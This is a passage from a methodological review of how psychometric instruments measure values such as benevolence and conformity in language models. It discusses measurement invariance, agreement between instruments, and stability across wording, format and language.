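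Centring also doesn't remove differences in how much of the scale models use. A model whose answers run from 1 to 6 will have more extreme centred scores than one whose answers run from 3 to 5, even if both rank the values in the same order. Dividing each model's scores by their spread would fix this, but it would also erase any real difference in how strongly the models prefer some values to others.

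Ye, Xie and colleagues centred the questionnaire and ValueBench scores of their 17 models, but the correlations still didn't match the circle. A uniform tendency to agree was therefore not the only problem.

### A value system derived from models' text

If Schwartz's ten values suit models poorly, another list might do better. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, built such a list from text that models had written. They had a language model identify the values expressed in tens of thousands of statements, then removed near-duplicates, which left 123 values. They wrote one request for advice per value, collected answers from 33 models under 21 prompts, and scored the answers with GPV. A principal component analysis of the 693 combinations of model and prompt produced five factors.

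| Factor | Typical values | Alpha | Correlation with benevolence | Correlation with conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.957 | 0.645 | −0.119 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.919 | 0.087 | −0.715 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.842 | 0.093 | 0.424 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, achievement | 0.761 | 0.109 | −0.133 |
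| Rationality | Objectivity, logic, neutrality | 0.722 | 0.117 | 0.171 |

Benevolence fits fairly clearly within social responsibility, but that factor is broader because it also includes equality, democracy and the public benefit, which Schwartz would place under universalism. Conformity correlates at 0.424 with rule-following, but its strongest correlation is with risk-taking, at −0.715. Schwartz's theory predicts that conformity opposes novelty and adventure, so the new system keeps part of his structure.

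This agreement is less impressive because 20 of the 21 prompts were value anchors like those Rozen and colleagues used. Each anchor was an instruction to answer as an assistant that desires, for example, an exciting life or a safe and stable society. Models wrote the text, but much of the variation between the 693 combinations came from a list taken from Schwartz's theory. The factors may partly describe how models respond to those instructions.

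The number of values in each factor also helps explain the high alphas. Social responsibility has 43 values, so an average correlation of only about 0.34 between them is enough to produce an alpha of 0.957.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues tested the competing structures with confirmatory factor analysis. Their five factors had a CFI of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. All three are far below the usual standard of 0.90. On RMSEA, where lower is better, the five factors fit worst, at 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the four groups and 0.11 for the ten values.

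The comparison also gave the new system an advantage. The researchers had dropped values that didn't load clearly on a factor, and they fitted the structure to half of the data before testing it on the other half. For Schwartz's system, they assigned the values in their own list to his categories by similarity of meaning, without using his items. The results give reason to doubt that the ten values describe models' text well, but they don't show that five factors are the right replacement.

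### Making models rank instead of rate

Forced ranking is one way to counter the tendency to agree. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a *Q-sort*, in which respondents arrange statements in columns from highest to lowest priority and each column holds a fixed number. Their version has nine columns and 140 moral statements written to cover Schwartz's 19 values. The top and bottom columns hold eight statements each and the middle one holds 28, so even a respondent who agrees with every statement has to put eight at the bottom.

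In a sample of 35 people from 22 countries, the researchers found three shared viewpoints, which they named empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (eight), and liberty and accountability (five). Twelve models then ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, giving 240 rankings. The match between the models' structure and the human one varied considerably between model families and noticeably with the phrasing of the prompt.

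The analysis groups people with similar rankings, whereas Schwartz's theory groups items, so these three viewpoints are not an alternative to the ten values. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of models with people is also mismatched, because the human structure comes from differences between people's viewpoints, while each model's structure comes from mostly random differences between ten repeats of the same task. Two of the Qwen3 models gave nearly the same ranking every time, and a perfectly consistent model would have no structure to compare. In such cases, the researchers instead correlate the model's average ranking with the human viewpoints. That simpler measure seems more informative for every model.

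Ranking doesn't remove social desirability bias either, because a model can still rank the most respectable statements highest. Didenko and colleagues review a wider dispute over forced choice, including a warning from survey researchers that it may replace one response effect with another.

### Measurement invariance

Evidence about correlations isn't enough to compare levels. Saying that one model is more benevolent than another also requires *measurement invariance*, which means that items relate to the construct in the same way in every group. The usual equation for the answer to one item is

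x = τ + λη + ε

Here η is the respondent's true level of the value, λ is the item's loading, and ε is error. The intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero. Researchers test invariance in three steps, adding a restriction each time and checking whether the model fits much worse. By a common rule, a step passes if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01.

1. *Configural invariance* means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. The loadings and intercepts can differ.
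2. *Metric invariance* means that the loadings λ are also equal. A one-unit difference in the value then changes the answers by the same amount in every group, so researchers can compare how the value relates to other variables.
3. *Scalar invariance* means that the intercepts τ are equal as well. Respondents with the same level of the value then have the same expected answers whichever group they belong to, so averages become comparable.

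Suppose models A and B are equally benevolent, with η = 1, and every item has a loading of 0.8. Model A has an intercept of 4 on all six benevolence items, so its expected answer to each is 4.8. Model B has the same intercept on four of the items. The other two mention close friends, and B rates them lower because its developer trained it not to imply that it has close friends. Its intercept on those two is 2.5, so its expected answer to each is 3.3.

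Model A averages 4.8, and model B averages (4 × 4.8 + 2 × 3.3)/6 = 4.3. Anyone who assumed equal intercepts would conclude that B's benevolence is lower by 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6 units. If the two models give the same answers to everything else, B's average over all 57 items is lower by 3/57, or 0.05, so centring only reduces the gap between their benevolence averages from 0.5 to 0.45.

The PVQ-RR mostly has metric but not scalar invariance across the 49 human groups. Lin requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answers on a scale with a few ordered options, before researchers compare people's average scores with models'. For comparisons between models, Lin says only that researchers may need to establish invariance.

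The usual multi-group test is hard to run on models because it needs many respondents in each group. If each model is a group and its runs are the respondents, the runs differ by chance and not in benevolence (η), so the analysis can't estimate the loadings. If all of a model's intercepts are shifted by the same amount, the analysis also can't distinguish that shift from a different level of benevolence.

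There are three partial substitutes. Rozen and colleagues' characters differ in their values, so a multi-group test could compare the characters that two models play, though not the models' default answers. A test could also treat models as the respondents and prompts as the groups, which would show whether a new wording changes the intercepts. The simplest check is to compare two models item by item. In the example, the gap is zero on four items and 1.5 on the other two, a clear sign that something other than benevolence separates the models. If the gap were the same on all six items, this check wouldn't show whether the models really differed or every intercept had shifted.

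### How strict the standard should be

Survey researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. In 2021 the political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued that the problem is overstated. On a scale with fixed ends, answers bunch together when a group's average is close to one end, which weakens the correlations between items. Groups with different averages can therefore fail the test even if everyone understands the items in the same way. Welzel and colleagues also argued that the items for a value may jointly define it rather than reflect one underlying cause, in which case they needn't correlate. They thought it better to test a measure by checking whether national averages relate to other national characteristics as theory predicts, and found that the averages can do so even when the measure fails invariance tests.

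The sociologist Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that factor models for ordered answers can already handle answers that bunch near the end of a scale. They found too little theoretical support for treating values as something the items define. They also pointed out that relating averages to other variables assumes the averages are comparable, so it can't replace a test of that assumption. In two worked examples, they showed that ignoring a lack of invariance can substantially change a study's conclusions.

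Welzel's point about bunching clearly applies to language models, whose benevolence scores are often close to the top. The statistical remedy that Meuleman and colleagues recommend may also work less well here, because it needs answers spread over several options. There is reason to be stricter with models than with people, because people in every country have friends and relatives a benevolence item can refer to, whereas models seem to differ in whether they accept that such an item applies to them at all. A half-point gap that comes from two items is therefore poor evidence of a difference in benevolence. A two-point gap would be much harder to attribute to intercepts if it were similar on all six items and also appeared when the models answered in their own words.

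## How highly different models rate benevolence and conformity

Several studies have compared models' scores on each value without first testing measurement invariance, so two models with equal scores may not hold a value equally strongly. Their results can still show whether different instruments rank benevolence and conformity roughly the same among a model's priorities. The four chatbots from 2023 differed on both values, but later studies cover as many as 106 models.

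### Value Portrait

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a test from realistic requests for advice. They collected 104 queries, half from people's conversations with chatbots and half from a Reddit forum and the Dear Abby newspaper column. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each query. About 46 people rated each of the 520 replies for similarity to their own thoughts, and the raters also completed a 21-item version of the PVQ.

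A reply counts as a benevolence item if how strongly people identified with it correlated with their benevolence scores at 0.3 or higher. In one query, a step-parent has made a seven-year-old finish a level of a video game. A reply warning that this might put the child off correlated with benevolence at 0.316. Another reply, suggesting involving a trusted adult when a friend is using drugs, correlated with conformity at 0.526. With this method, nobody has to judge which value a text expresses. Han, Choi and colleagues checked 20 items from each of two earlier datasets in a similar way, and the original label matched people's own scores for one item in the first dataset and two in the second.

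Some of these links are probably accidental. With 46 raters, two unrelated scores correlate beyond ±0.3 about 4 per cent of the time. Across the 5,200 correlations checked (520 replies and ten values), about 220 would pass that threshold by chance, and the study found 549. One odd example is a reply advising a lonely person to contact family and old friends, which correlated with benevolence at −0.337 and with achievement at 0.488. Accidental items would mostly pull a centred score towards zero, so they are unlikely to explain why a value ranks highest, but they do make the scores less precise.

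Between February and April 2025, 44 models rated the replies on the PVQ's six-point scale. The researchers averaged each model's answers over six prompts and centred the scores. Averaging the 44 published profiles gives this order for the top six values:

| Value | Average centred score |
|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.42 |
| Security | 0.29 |
| Self-direction | 0.27 |
| Universalism | 0.22 |
| Stimulation | 0.07 |
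| Conformity | 0.05 |

Benevolence is the highest-scoring value in 24 of the 44 models. It also varies much more between models than conformity does, with a standard deviation of 0.30 compared with 0.12. Two versions of Mistral Small, released a few months apart, have the lowest benevolence score (−0.22) and the second highest (0.92). Three versions of GPT-4o scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.53, in order of release. A score therefore applies to a specific version of a model, which the product name alone doesn't identify.

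Han, Choi and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to value benevolence and gave it Schwartz's definition. Its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They concluded that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Imprecise items seem at least as likely to explain the result, since Chetvergov and colleagues found that models recognise benevolence in text more reliably than any other value. GPT-4o's benevolence score also started high, which left less room for it to rise.

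### What size and reasoning training change

Larger models and models trained to reason before answering tend to score higher on benevolence in Value Portrait. But larger models' scores are also more spread out. The scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model all lie between −0.10 and 0.06, while those of the 14-billion-parameter version range from −0.78 to 0.81.

Dividing a model's benevolence score by the standard deviation of its own ten scores roughly corrects for this. The table shows the results for three pairs of models that differ in reasoning and three pairs that differ in size ("7B" means seven billion parameters).

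| Comparison | Benevolence | Benevolence ÷ own spread | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with reasoning | 0.65 → 0.95 | 1.6 → 1.8 | 0.15 → 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, without and with reasoning | 0.65 → 0.81 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1 | 0.51 → 0.78 | 1.5 → 1.7 | 0.06 → −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 0.47 → 0.68 | 1.4 → 1.4 | −0.19 → 0.18 |
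| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B and 14B | 0.34 → 0.72 | 2.5 → 2.1 | 0.09 → −0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12B and 27B | 0.40 → 0.36 | 1.9 → 1.3 | −0.03 → 0.15 |

After the correction, benevolence ratings no longer rise with model size in any of the three families. The effect of reasoning on benevolence is smaller but still present, at about 14 per cent in each pair. Conformity ratings fall slightly with reasoning and show no consistent trend with size. The published scores have no margins of error, so the smallest of these changes may be due to chance.

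### 106 models beside the World Values Survey

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people on 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to religion, politics, economics and society. The people answered between 2017 and 2022, without any added context. The models answered every question in 625 contexts, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy.

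The paper's total of 31.8 million queries is about twice what its other figures imply. Each model had 242 × 625 = 151,250 queries, which matches the paper's rounded figure of 150,000, so 106 models would make 16.0 million. The reported total is exactly 2 × 106 × 150,000. Asking everything twice, once for a direct answer and once with step-by-step reasoning, would produce that total. The paper compares those two modes but doesn't explain the figure.

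The survey doesn't use Schwartz's values, so five language models classified each question by the values it reflects, using a majority vote. Answers are scaled from 0 to 1, and a person's score on a value is the average over its questions. One question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, and Zhang and colleagues took their unanimity as a sign of high confidence. But loyalty to friends is a benevolence item in the PVQ-40, whose items *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reprints. Majority voting reduces the effect of occasional errors by individual models, but it can't correct errors they share.

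The paper lists the top three values for 22 of the models. Stimulation came first in 11 of them, including every GPT model listed, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Achievement came first in five, self-direction in three, universalism in two and hedonism in one. Benevolence never came first, but it was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and five small open models. Conformity was in the top three only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it came third in both.

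The human results are a reason to doubt the mapping. By this method, people's top three values are universalism, power and conformity. But Schwartz and Cieciuch found benevolence at the top in the median human group, and *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites cross-cultural research in which power usually comes last.

Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that advanced models cluster tightly outside the range of human values. Their distance measure combines the gap between two groups' average scores with the difference in how much scores vary within each group. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the nearest country. The gap between averages accounted for about 92 per cent of the squared distance.

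These scores aren't centred, though, so a general tendency to give high answers would count as distance. A model that scored 0.16 higher than people on all ten values would be 0.16 × √10 = 0.51 away from them, further apart than any two countries are, even though it had the same priorities.

Some of the models also lie well within the human range by the paper's own figures. Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey respondents into five clusters, and the centre of the most distant one, which contains about a tenth of respondents, is 0.691 from the global average. Six of the 22 models, including both Claude models, are closer to the average than that cluster's centre.

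Models also appear to vary little partly because of how they are scored. For each context, a model's score is the average of all its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, which removes chance variation. A person gives only one answer to each question, so any chance variation stays in the score.

### Smaller comparisons

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave the PVQ-40 to ten leading models. The models rated self-direction, universalism and benevolence high and conformity low. Their value profiles correlated with each other above 0.85, except for Gemini's, which correlated at 0.70.

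*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) used the same questionnaire with Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 but reports results only for the four broad groups of values. The odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for self-transcendence items, which include benevolence, as for openness items. Conservation items, which include conformity, were rated about the same as openness items.

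DeepSeek rated power and achievement especially low, and its explanations suggest this was partly because it treated such items as inapplicable to an AI. For example, it rejected an item about impressing others on the grounds that an AI has no personal goals. Gemini also disclaimed any personal desire to impress, but it applied the item to itself by comparing ambition to performing its functions well, and chose "a little like me".

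In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to models including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. The models all emphasized universalism and concern for others, but differed noticeably on benevolence, self-direction and adherence to rules. Value Compass, a public platform that scores text written by models, places benevolence among the top four values and conformity in the middle group with achievement and tradition.

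| Study | Instrument | Models | Rank of benevolence | Rank of conformity | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Choi and colleagues | Value Portrait | 44 | 1st on average | 6th on average | Standard deviation 0.30 for benevolence, 0.12 for conformity |
| Zhang and colleagues | World Values Survey | 106 (ranks for 22) | Top three in 6 of 22 | Top three in 2 of 22 | Distance from the human average 0.41 to 1.51 |
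| *Knowing But Not Doing* | PVQ-40 | 10 | High | Low | Profiles correlate above 0.85, except Gemini's (0.70) |
| Segerer | PVQ-40 | 3 | Broad group ranks 1st | Broad group level with openness | Largest on self-enhancement and openness |
| Loewen-Colón and colleagues | PVQ-RR | Several | – | – | Notable on benevolence and rules |
| Value Compass | Text written by models | – | 1st to 4th | 5th to 7th | – |

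### The same models under two instruments

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the exception in this table, and its models are mostly newer than those in Value Portrait. But the two studies share several models, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the instrument from that of the model's generation.

| Model | Top three in Value Portrait | Top three in the World Values Survey mapping |
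|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Benevolence, security, universalism | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Security, benevolence, self-direction | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Security, benevolence, universalism | Self-direction, universalism, hedonism |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Security, benevolence, universalism | Self-direction, achievement, stimulation |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Stimulation, security, self-direction | Achievement, benevolence, hedonism |

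Benevolence ranks in the top three for the first four models in Value Portrait, but only for the fifth in the survey mapping. The results differ even for the same models, so model generation can't be the main cause. Generation does matter within Value Portrait, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.10 on benevolence, well below every version of GPT-4o.

Centring can't explain the reversal either, since it preserves the order of values within a model. It matters more for the claim that models lie outside the human range, and for comparisons between models. In Segerer's uncentred results, for example, ChatGPT gave the highest ratings in all four groups of values, which may reflect a general tendency to agree.

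Ceiling effects explain another disagreement, over how much models differ on benevolence. Ye, Xie and colleagues scored free text from 17 models and found that they barely differed. Value Portrait found large differences because a benevolent person might only partly agree with some of its replies, and because some models use little of the scale's range. Scores in the survey mapping may also bunch at the ends of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's distance of 1.505 from the human average works out at about 0.48 per value, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1.

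That leaves the assignment of questions to values as the most likely cause of the reversal. Moving the question about friends from stimulation to benevolence would lower the stimulation score and raise the benevolence score of any model that calls friends very important. Rescoring the existing answers with labels from psychologists would test this without querying the models again.

Benevolence also ranks high in Value Portrait, the PVQ-40 and Value Compass. Conformity ranks in the middle or lower in all three, and power ranks low in Value Portrait and Value Compass. Stimulation ranks first only in the survey mapping, and Value Compass puts it in its lowest group.

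The effect of reasoning on benevolence hasn't been reproduced so far. When Zhang and colleagues prompted models to think step by step, hedonism and achievement rose most and benevolence hardly changed. Their test isn't a direct replication, however, because prompting an ordinary model to reason is different from training it to reason.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

The high correlations in *Knowing But Not Doing* show that nine of the ten models order the values similarly, while the people in the same study varied far more. A single model can therefore match the typical human order even though a group of models doesn't vary as people do.

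Most of the evidence suggests that models rank values in much the same order as people do. Value Compass describes its overall ranking as similar to the one researchers find across cultures, and both people and models usually put benevolence near the top. Zhang and colleagues' claim is about distance, so it could be true even if models and people ranked values in the same order.

Models may also exaggerate the typical human ranking of values. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, GPT-4o and people wrote morals for the same stories. GPT-4o's morals expressed security and benevolence more often than people's did, and power, achievement and hedonism less often. However, a language model identified which values each moral expressed.

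Han, Choi and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-4o 25 demographic profiles, each specifying one characteristic, such as an age group, a religion or an income. Its benevolence score fell under every profile, and its conformity score rose under all but one. So GPT-4o presents itself as more benevolent and less conformist than almost every kind of person it portrayed.

The evidence is weaker for differences between particular models. Models differ on benevolence in both Value Portrait and the PVQ-RR, but the two instruments may not rate the same models as the most benevolent. Testing this would require giving both instruments to the same model versions and correlating the scores.

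## Whether a model's scores survive a change of wording, format or language

Benevolence ranks high in Value Portrait but lower in the scores that Zhang and colleagues derived from the World Values Survey. The two instruments differ in their questions, response format and scoring, any of which could explain the disagreement. To find the cause, researchers need to change one of these at a time and check whether the change affects the level of a score, the order of models on a value, or the order of values within a model.

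### Early tests of stability

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small talk changes the values a model expresses. Each of 21 models exchanged a few messages with a copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, then answered the PVQ-40. The paper measured *ipsative stability*, the correlation between a model's ranking of the ten values after one topic and its ranking after another. It ranged from 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model.

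The researchers also measured *rank-order stability*, which is whether individuals keep the same order when ranked on a single value. Here the individuals were characters that one model played, either 60 from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. Mixtral again did best, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.50. Two studies that followed people for two and eight years found 0.57 and 0.66. With the Tolkien characters, Mixtral's correlation fell to about 0.16 when the conversation grew from three messages to 43, because the characters drifted towards the same value profile. The low correlations show that these models were poor at staying in character, but they don't measure whether one model consistently outranks another on benevolence.

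Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had GPT-4 generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations between four languages, and reviewed the questions themselves. They checked whether a model kept the same stance when a question was paraphrased, translated or replaced with a related one, and when the model answered in its own words. On their measure, 0 means identical answers and 0.46 means a complete reversal.

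Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people. Across related questions on the same topic, Llama 3 scored 0.19 on average and people scored 0.29. Llama 3's scores varied by topic, from about 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia. Models were usually somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers, and most of the smaller models favoured answer options in a particular position.

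A model that always splits its probability evenly between supporting and opposing something counts as perfectly consistent on this measure, although it has no stance. That may be one reason base models, which have not had further training to follow instructions, usually scored as more consistent than their fine-tuned versions.

Reversed items are a harder test than paraphrases, because a model that agrees with everything would easily pass a paraphrase test. Didenko and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. The correlation between scores on ordinary and reversed items was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 for the models.

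Zhang and colleagues argue that models' answers to subjective questions vary unpredictably. They tested this by repeating identical prompts in an emoji-prediction task, so their test did not cover values or changes of wording.

### The same situations as ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared response formats more directly than earlier studies had. It used 5,144 situations from four existing collections: 104 everyday requests for advice from Value Portrait, 3,000 dilemmas about AI, 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 680 moral dilemmas. Each situation comes with ready-made responses, five in Value Portrait and two in the other collections. The study presented every situation to 35 configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Twenty had been trained to follow instructions and 15 were base models.

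1. In the *rating* format, the model sees one response at a time and rates how similar it is to its own thoughts, using the six phrases of the PVQ scale.
2. In the *choice* format, it picks between two responses. Every pair appears twice, with the order reversed the second time.
3. In the *free-answer* format, it sees no responses and writes what should be done and why.
4. Finally, it chooses between its own free answer and each ready-made response, again in both orders.

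Each model also answered the PVQ-40 separately. The temperature was 0, with one answer per request.

The formats can give different results for the same situation. In one involving a possible divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but in the choice format a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When the model answered freely, it wrote about legal advice, planning and regaining control.

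To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers scored each pair 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged these scores within each collection, then across the four collections with equal weight, and subtracted 0.5, the score expected by chance. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers for this calculation.

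Ten of the 17 models met all the study's criteria, with a median of 0.228. Counting ties as half, the typical model in this group chose its higher-rated response about 73 per cent of the time, and the best, Qwen3.6 27B, did so about 86 per cent of the time. The other seven missed the criteria because they did not have enough usable answers in each collection. All 17 had positive, statistically significant results in every collection.

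### Whether the value profile stays the same

A model's choices can match what its ratings predict even if its value profile differs between formats. To get the profiles, the team scored the ready-made responses and the free answers with ValueLlama, the scorer from the GPV method. They weighted the scores of the ready-made responses by the model's ratings or choices. Then, for each model, they correlated the rankings of the ten values between formats.

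| Formats compared | Models | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choice and free answer | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Rating and free answer | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| PVQ-40 and free answer | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

With only ten values, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The 0.73 correlation also has an advantage over the others, because the rating and choice profiles use the same scores for the same ready-made responses, so any scoring error affects both in the same way. The free answers are new text, which brings new scoring errors.

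Didenko and colleagues cite the near-zero correlation between PVQ-40 and free-text scores as a reason to use only one format. They report the result correctly. The median correlation in *STONIC* is 0.0367, and eight of the 14 correlations are positive. But Chetvergov and colleagues treat the result as descriptive, because the PVQ-40's descriptions of people don't correspond to the free-text situations. The comparison changes the questions and scoring as well as the format.

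The average ranks of the values suggest that format is not the main cause.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Rating | Choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Across all ten values, the PVQ-40 ranks correlate at 0.15 with the free-answer ranks and at only 0.10 with the rating ranks, although the PVQ-40 and the rating format both use six-point ratings of similarity to oneself. The profile therefore changed with the move from portraits to situations, even when the models didn't have to write anything. These averages cover slightly different sets of models, so small differences mean little, but conformity's move from ninth place to first is hard to explain this way. Benevolence is steadier, ranking between first and fourth in every format.

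The choice of situations affects the profile too. A value's free-answer score depends on how often the value comes up and whether the model then supports it. ValueLlama detected universalism in only 4.5 per cent of free answers, nearly all of which supported it, and self-direction in 28.5 per cent, with much weaker support. Universalism may therefore rank ninth only because few of the situations called for it. The top-ranked value also differed between collections of situations. It was benevolence in Value Portrait, conformity in the everyday dilemmas, and security in the other two.

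The choice of scorer also changes a model's value profile. When the team replaced ValueLlama with a classifier that detects whether a value is present, the two profiles of the same free answers had a median correlation of 0.39, about as low as the correlation between ratings and free answers. Some disagreement is expected, since a text can mention power in order to reject it. But ValueLlama also matched human judgement poorly. Three people labelled the values in each of 200 free answers, and on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, ValueLlama scored 0.585 and the classifier 0.784.

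### Option order and a model's own answers

Every pair appears in both orders, so each position would be chosen exactly half the time if order had no effect. All 18 configurations with enough data differed significantly from this. Ten favoured the first position and eight the second. The largest bias was in Ministral 8B, which picked the first option 66 per cent of the time.

The median size of the position bias in the study's published figures, regardless of direction, is about 0.075, so the typical model picked its favoured position 57.5 per cent of the time. The study's median effect of 0.02 understates this because biases in opposite directions cancel. A model that chose on content alone would pick each position once across the two orders, so a share of 57.5 per cent implies that the model picked the same position in both orders for at least 15 per cent of pairs.

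Models strongly preferred their own free answers to the ready-made responses. The researchers scored each comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the other response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations with enough data had positive average scores, with a median of 0.79. Models therefore tend to pick what they wrote, but this doesn't necessarily mean their values are consistent. A model might prefer its own answer because of its style or because it is more detailed.

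### Why a missing answer is not a zero

Several of these results cover only about half of the 35 configurations because the team excluded unusable answers rather than scoring them as neutral. Thirteen of the 15 base models produced no usable ratings because they did not reply with one of the six permitted phrases. Yet 14 of the 15 gave usable free answers at least 96 per cent of the time, so the missing ratings are evidence of how well these models follow instructions rather than of their values.

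If a model gives usable answers to 40 per cent of the benevolence items, with an average centred score of +0.7, entering 0 for the rest would lower its score to 0.28. The model would then look less benevolent than one that had the same preferences but followed the answer format more often. Instruction training would seem to make models more benevolent when it had only taught them to use the scale.

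Leaving answers out can also skew the results, because a model that refuses most of the hardest dilemmas is then scored mainly on the easier ones. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore require at least 80 per cent usable data in every collection before they count a result as supported.

None of the 35 configurations met that standard for the value profiles, partly because ValueLlama found no value in 47 per cent of the free answers. The team examined eight answers that ValueLlama had scored as zero but in which another scorer had found a strong value, and all eight explicitly stated a value. The estimated correlations between profiles therefore fall short of the study's own standard of evidence.

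### Kendall's W, with a small example

*STONIC* mostly tests whether one model's values keep their order. In *GYROval*, published in September 2026, Didenko and colleagues test whether different models keep their order on the same value. They use Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the models rank identically in every condition and 0 if every model has the same average rank across conditions.

Suppose three versions of a questionnaire rank four models.

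| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average sum is 7.5. Squaring each model's distance from that average and adding the results gives S = 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35. With m versions and n models, the largest possible S is m²(n³ − n)/12, which here is 9 × 60/12 = 45. So W = 35/45 = 0.78. Tied ranks require a correction to this formula.

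W is easier to interpret when converted to the average correlation between pairs of rankings, (mW − 1)/(m − 1). In the example this is (3 × 0.78 − 1)/2, or about 0.67. Unrelated rankings have an expected W of 1/m, which is 0.50 for two versions but only 0.14 for seven, so the same W can be well above chance in one study but not in another. To allow for this, Didenko and colleagues compared each W with the values from 20,000 sets of random rankings.

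W doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If version 2 raised every model's score by a fifth of the scale, the ranks, and therefore W, would stay the same.

### Twenty models on two cultural axes

GYROval has 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options. Half of the scenarios measure an axis from sacred to secular values, and half measure an axis from obedient to emancipative values, which stress individual choice and equality. A model's score is the share of its answers that favour the secular or emancipative option. The axes come from the Inglehart–Welzel map of cultures, and scores on them can't be converted into scores for Schwartz's values, such as benevolence or conformity.

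The scenarios cover seven topics and four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging someone else's behaviour. Twenty models answered in English at temperature 0. Eleven of them also answered a Russian translation, and answered the English version again at the temperature their developers recommend.

| What changed | Versions | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | Chance (95th percentile) |
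|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Topic | 7 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Language | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Every W is above the chance range, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that the order of models survives all four changes, but this overstates how stable the order is across roles. On the sacred–secular axis, a W of 0.51 across four roles corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35. Having just 28 scenarios per role on each axis explains only some of the disagreement. In the researchers' simulations, a perfectly stable order gave an average correlation of about 0.56 with that many scenarios, and almost all the simulated values were above 0.35. Across topics on the same axis, the average correlation was 0.41, close to the 0.44 expected if the order were stable, so there is no sign that topic changed the order.

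Models at the extremes of the ranking changed position least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative axis and gpt-oss-120b from 4th to 18th on the secular one.

Scores varied a lot with role and topic. Averaged over all models and both axes, the share of secular or emancipative answers was 0.573 when models acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged someone else's behaviour, a difference of more than 22 per cent of the scale. By topic, the share ranged from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family. Each role and topic has its own scenarios, which may explain some of these shifts. The shifts also differed between models, which changed the models' order. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek v3.2's score varied by 0.07 across roles and GigaChat 2 Max's by 0.46.

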